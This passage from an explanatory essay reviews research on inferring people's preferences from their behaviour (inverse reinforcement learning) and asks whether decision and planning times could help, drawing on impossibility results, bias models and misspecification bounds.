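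Another of their results doesn't depend on it. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in any explanation and make the planner pursue the opposite of what it receives, the behaviour is the same and the program is about as long. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether the friend likes or hates beaches.

They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or how sensibly they pursue it, which observation alone can't supply. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

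### Does timing get round the problem?

Timing doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the proof applies to any record of behaviour, including one that lists the time of each action. A planner that produces the friend's route regardless of her goals could also produce her pauses.

The drift-diffusion model has the same problem. Someone with a threshold of 1 who prefers the film to the museum with strength 1 picks the film 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Someone who prefers the museum with strength 1, but whose evidence drifts towards whichever option they like less, makes the same choices with the same response times.

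To rule this person out, we have to assume that evidence drifts towards the better option. That assumption also rules out the explanation that the friend wants nothing and so chooses at random. So far, we haven't used response times to rule out either possibility.

Response times can rule out the simplest version of the explanation that she wants exactly the actions she performs, but not the explanation itself. In the simplest version, every action she performs has a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0. All her decisions should then take equally long on average, so this version is wrong if she hesitates at some junctions and not at others. But we can account for the hesitation by giving larger rewards to the actions she takes more quickly. We therefore can't use timing to determine whether she values turning left for its own sake or because it leads to the beach, and we still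 have to assume that she plans ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann do consider one kind of time: how long a hypothetical program takes to run, not how long a real person thinks. They show that penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the absurd explanations, because we can rewrite the programs for those explanations to run almost as fast as one that simply produces the behaviour.

Their poker example is closer to our question. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. We could distinguish them if we could see which calculation she made. Her response time might be a clue, since working out the odds could take longer than judging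 Bob's manner. To use it, we would need to know how long each takes her, which we could perhaps learn by timing her in games where we know what she wants.

### False beliefs and temptation

In practice, researchers avoid the impossibility result by assuming a particular kind of planner. Evans and colleagues, whose model allowed for people giving in to the temptation of doughnuts, assumed hyperbolic discounting. They used the same formula that Chabris and colleagues applied to delayed payments, but counted the delay in steps.

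With a discount rate of 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person would rather have $100 immediately. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth only $3.23, so they prefer to wait for the larger amount. They will change their mind on day 30, when the $100 is available immediately. A naive planner doesn't expect this kind of reversal, so they set off for the vegetarian café and give in when they pass the doughnut shop. A sophisticated planner expects it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

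Another possible explanation for the longer route is that the person was hoping for noodles, since it passes a noodle shop, which is closed. The model includes preferences, false beliefs and temptation together and gives each explanation a probability. When Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of the two routes in their own words, the three main kinds of explanation matched the model's.

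The evidence is weaker for the model's most striking inference, that the agent who chose doughnuts twice and the café once probably preferred the café. Only 27 of 50 people agreed, and a majority at least this large would occur about a third of the time if everyone had guessed. Even a clear majority would show only that people find the inference natural.

This model measures time in steps rather than seconds. Actual timings might help to distinguish the explanations. Someone who expected noodles would probably stop at the closed door, while someone avoiding doughnuts would walk past. The participants saw only drawings of routes, so the study couldn't test whether such pauses would help.

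### Learning how a person plans

We could try to learn the bias instead of guessing it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the observed behavior.

Two methods avoided the impossibility result. One first learned how the demonstrator plans from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The other had no known rewards, but it started with a near-optimal planner and then adapted it to the demonstrator.

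The demonstrators were programs moving around a 14-by-14 grid. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident. Each also had a version with random noise in its actions. To score a method, the researchers calculated what share of the maximum reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the rewards the method inferred. The table averages these scores over the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

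| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, starts near optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

Both learning methods worked fairly well for every kind of demonstrator. The method that assumed Boltzmann noise never failed badly either, but it did worse on average. The method that assumed optimal planning failed badly for some of the noisy demonstrators, scoring below 10%. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit of learning is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a neural network. This fits the first column, where the exact calculation wins, but learning does far better when there is noise. The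 results therefore seem more encouraging than their conclusion suggests.

When the planner and the rewards had to be learned together from scratch, the score fell to 3%. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

The experiments had no timing data, but researchers could also use tasks with known rewards to measure how long a person takes to plan.

### When irrationality helps

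A biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if we know the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars regardless of how much they value speed, so we can't infer that preference from the merge. A short-sighted driver who values speed highly tries to overtake by going off the road, which reveals the preference.

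The simulation of this task had four possible reward functions, so a guess would give the true one a probability of 25%. The inference typically gave it 50% when the driver looked 3 steps ahead, 44% at 5 steps, and 25% at 7 steps, which is no better than guessing. In 20 small, randomly generated problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality also improved the inference at some level of severity.

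Random noise in choices can help for a similar reason. Someone who always takes the better option shows only which is better, while someone who makes mistakes at a predictable rate also shows how much better it is. Decision times could provide the same information about a person who never makes mistakes.

These benefits depend on a roughly correct model of the demonstrator. When Chan and colleagues wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, inference from biased demonstrators could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do much better than assuming Boltzmann noise.

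All the demonstrators were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that with real people, we can't check an inferred reward function against the true one, because we would have to infer the "true" one from behaviour too.

### How much damage can a small mismatch do?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so we need to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

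In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small mismatch between the demonstrator and the model of the demonstrator can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible. But a demonstrator that produces this error is contrived, because it differs from the model at precisely the actions in the dataset.

For the encouraging result, let $\theta$ be the true weights in the reward function and $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones. Then

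$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat\theta - \theta\rVert^2\big] \leq \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $D$ measures the average mismatch between the real and assumed probabilities of each action (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The constant $c$ measures how sharply the evidence distinguishes one set of weights from another. If $D = 0.01$ and $c = 0.5$, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. Halving the mismatch halves the limit on the squared error.

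This requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate, making chocolate more rewarding must never push them towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition. In their experiments, however, including one based on real human demonstrations, small mismatches did not cause large errors.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, and they object to measuring error by the distance between weights. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for going to the beach are very close but lead to opposite actions, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same one. They use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving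 in the same order. They also point out that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often log-concavity holds in practice.

Neither paper covers timing, but the formula suggests how the limit would change if we treated each action and its time as a single observation. The mismatch $D$ could not shrink, but it could grow, because the model might be wrong about times as well as actions. $c$ could also grow, because the times carry extra information. If timing doubled $c$, the limit would tighten only if $D$ less than doubled. This fits the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, in which an accurate timing model improved goal recognition and a poor one made it worse.

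### Estimating a planning budget without a clock

The main alternative to measuring planning time is to infer from people's actions how far they planned. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give each person a planning budget $b$, the number of steps for which they search before acting. In state $s$, the probability of action $a$ is

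$$P(a \mid s, R) = \sum_b P(b)\, P(a \mid s, R, b)$$

The method finds the reward function and the distribution of budgets that together make the observed actions most probable.

A Boltzmann-rational model can't do this, because its errors depend only on how good each option is. It predicts the same behaviour whether the best route is obvious or hard to find. A person with a small budget takes the best route when it is obvious and misses it when it is hidden. If the friend goes to the far beach whenever there is a direct bus, but to the near one whenever she would have to change, she probably prefers the far beach and doesn't plan very thoroughly. (She might also just dislike changing buses, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.)

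Trying every possible budget often takes only one search, because many search methods improve their answer step by step. A search of 20 steps also shows what the person would have done after 1 step, 2 steps and so on.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. It predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and inferred almost perfectly how far ahead they looked. The researchers attributed the remaining mistakes to errors in the inferred rewards. So even under ideal conditions, the method inferred how far the agents planned more accurately than what they wanted.

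The gains in prediction were small with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out, the method identified 84.0% of the colours when it grouped players by skill, and the Boltzmann version identified 83.9%. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves when it grouped players by skill, and a version that instead varied how much players relied on their search predicted 43.8%.

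The chess budgets were larger for stronger players and in games with longer time limits, which suggests that they reflect real thinking. But the method received the type of game but not the time spent on each move. It also learned how good each position was before it estimated the budgets, and nearly all chess players want to win, so the test shows that we can estimate planning from actions when we already know the goal.

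### Adding a clock

We could add timing to this model by including the probability of the observed planning time $t$ for each budget:

$$P(a, t \mid s, R) = \sum_b P(b)\, P(a \mid s, R, b)\, P(t \mid b)$$

Suppose the friend in the trip example is equally likely to prefer either beach, and equally likely to have planned briefly or thoroughly. If she prefers the near beach, she goes there 90% of the time however she plans. If she prefers the far one, she goes to the near one 90% of the time after brief planning, but only 10% of the time after thorough planning. She pauses for a long time in 80% of cases when she plans thoroughly and 20% when she plans briefly.

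| What we observe | Odds that she prefers the near beach |
|---|---|
| She goes to the near beach | 1.8 to 1 |
| She goes there after a short pause | 1.2 to 1 |
| She goes there after a long pause | 3.5 to 1 |

If we ignore timing, we treat a demonstrator's quick trip and her slow one as equally good evidence of what she wants, even though the slow trip tells us much more when we take timing into account.

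Her pause over the film and the museum suggested the opposite, a weak preference, because she already knew those options and was comparing them. Here, she may have been discovering her options. But if she spent the ten minutes unable to decide between the beaches, the pause would again suggest a weak preference. A model therefore has to consider both explanations.

Recent work on learning from demonstrations still tends to ignore timing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the data as sequences of states and actions, and *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* reviews inverse reinforcement learning and response-time models as separate approaches. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies agents that decide when to stop gathering information, but its analyst learns from what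 they choose when they stop, across settings with different stopping costs, and not from how long they took.

The closest direct comparison is the Sokoban research by Zhang and colleagues, which tested goal recognition with and without planning times. The methods selected from a few possible goals and did not estimate how much people valued them, so we can't use the results to say how much timing would improve a reward function learned from real demonstrations.

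### Pauses and speed in robot demonstrations

When a person controls a robot to show it a task, the recording may include their pauses. If the system records an action ten times a second and the person stops to think for 4 seconds, the recording will contain 40 consecutive actions of staying still.

A Boltzmann-rational model could interpret these very badly, because it treats each one as a separate decision not to move. Suppose the person's only alternative is to move, and moving is worth 1 more than staying. With $\beta = 1$, the chance of staying is 27% each time. Under a rival reward function that values both equally, it is 50%. If a single pause is recorded as 40 such actions, the evidence favours the rival by about 60 billion to one.

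Deleting the still moments prevents this mistake, but it also removes the evidence about planning. A semi-Markov model, in which each action has its own duration, could keep the pause as a single event, but it would still need a way to interpret the duration. Someone who carries a full cup slowly over a laptop probably wants to avoid a spill, so the robot should learn to move slowly there too. If they stopped beforehand to work out a route, the robot need not copy the stop.

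Equipment can also cause delays. *Inverse Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a way to learn rewards from demonstrations with delayed signals, which can occur in remote surgery and underwater exploration. A remote surgeon who pauses may be thinking about the next cut or waiting for the video to catch up.
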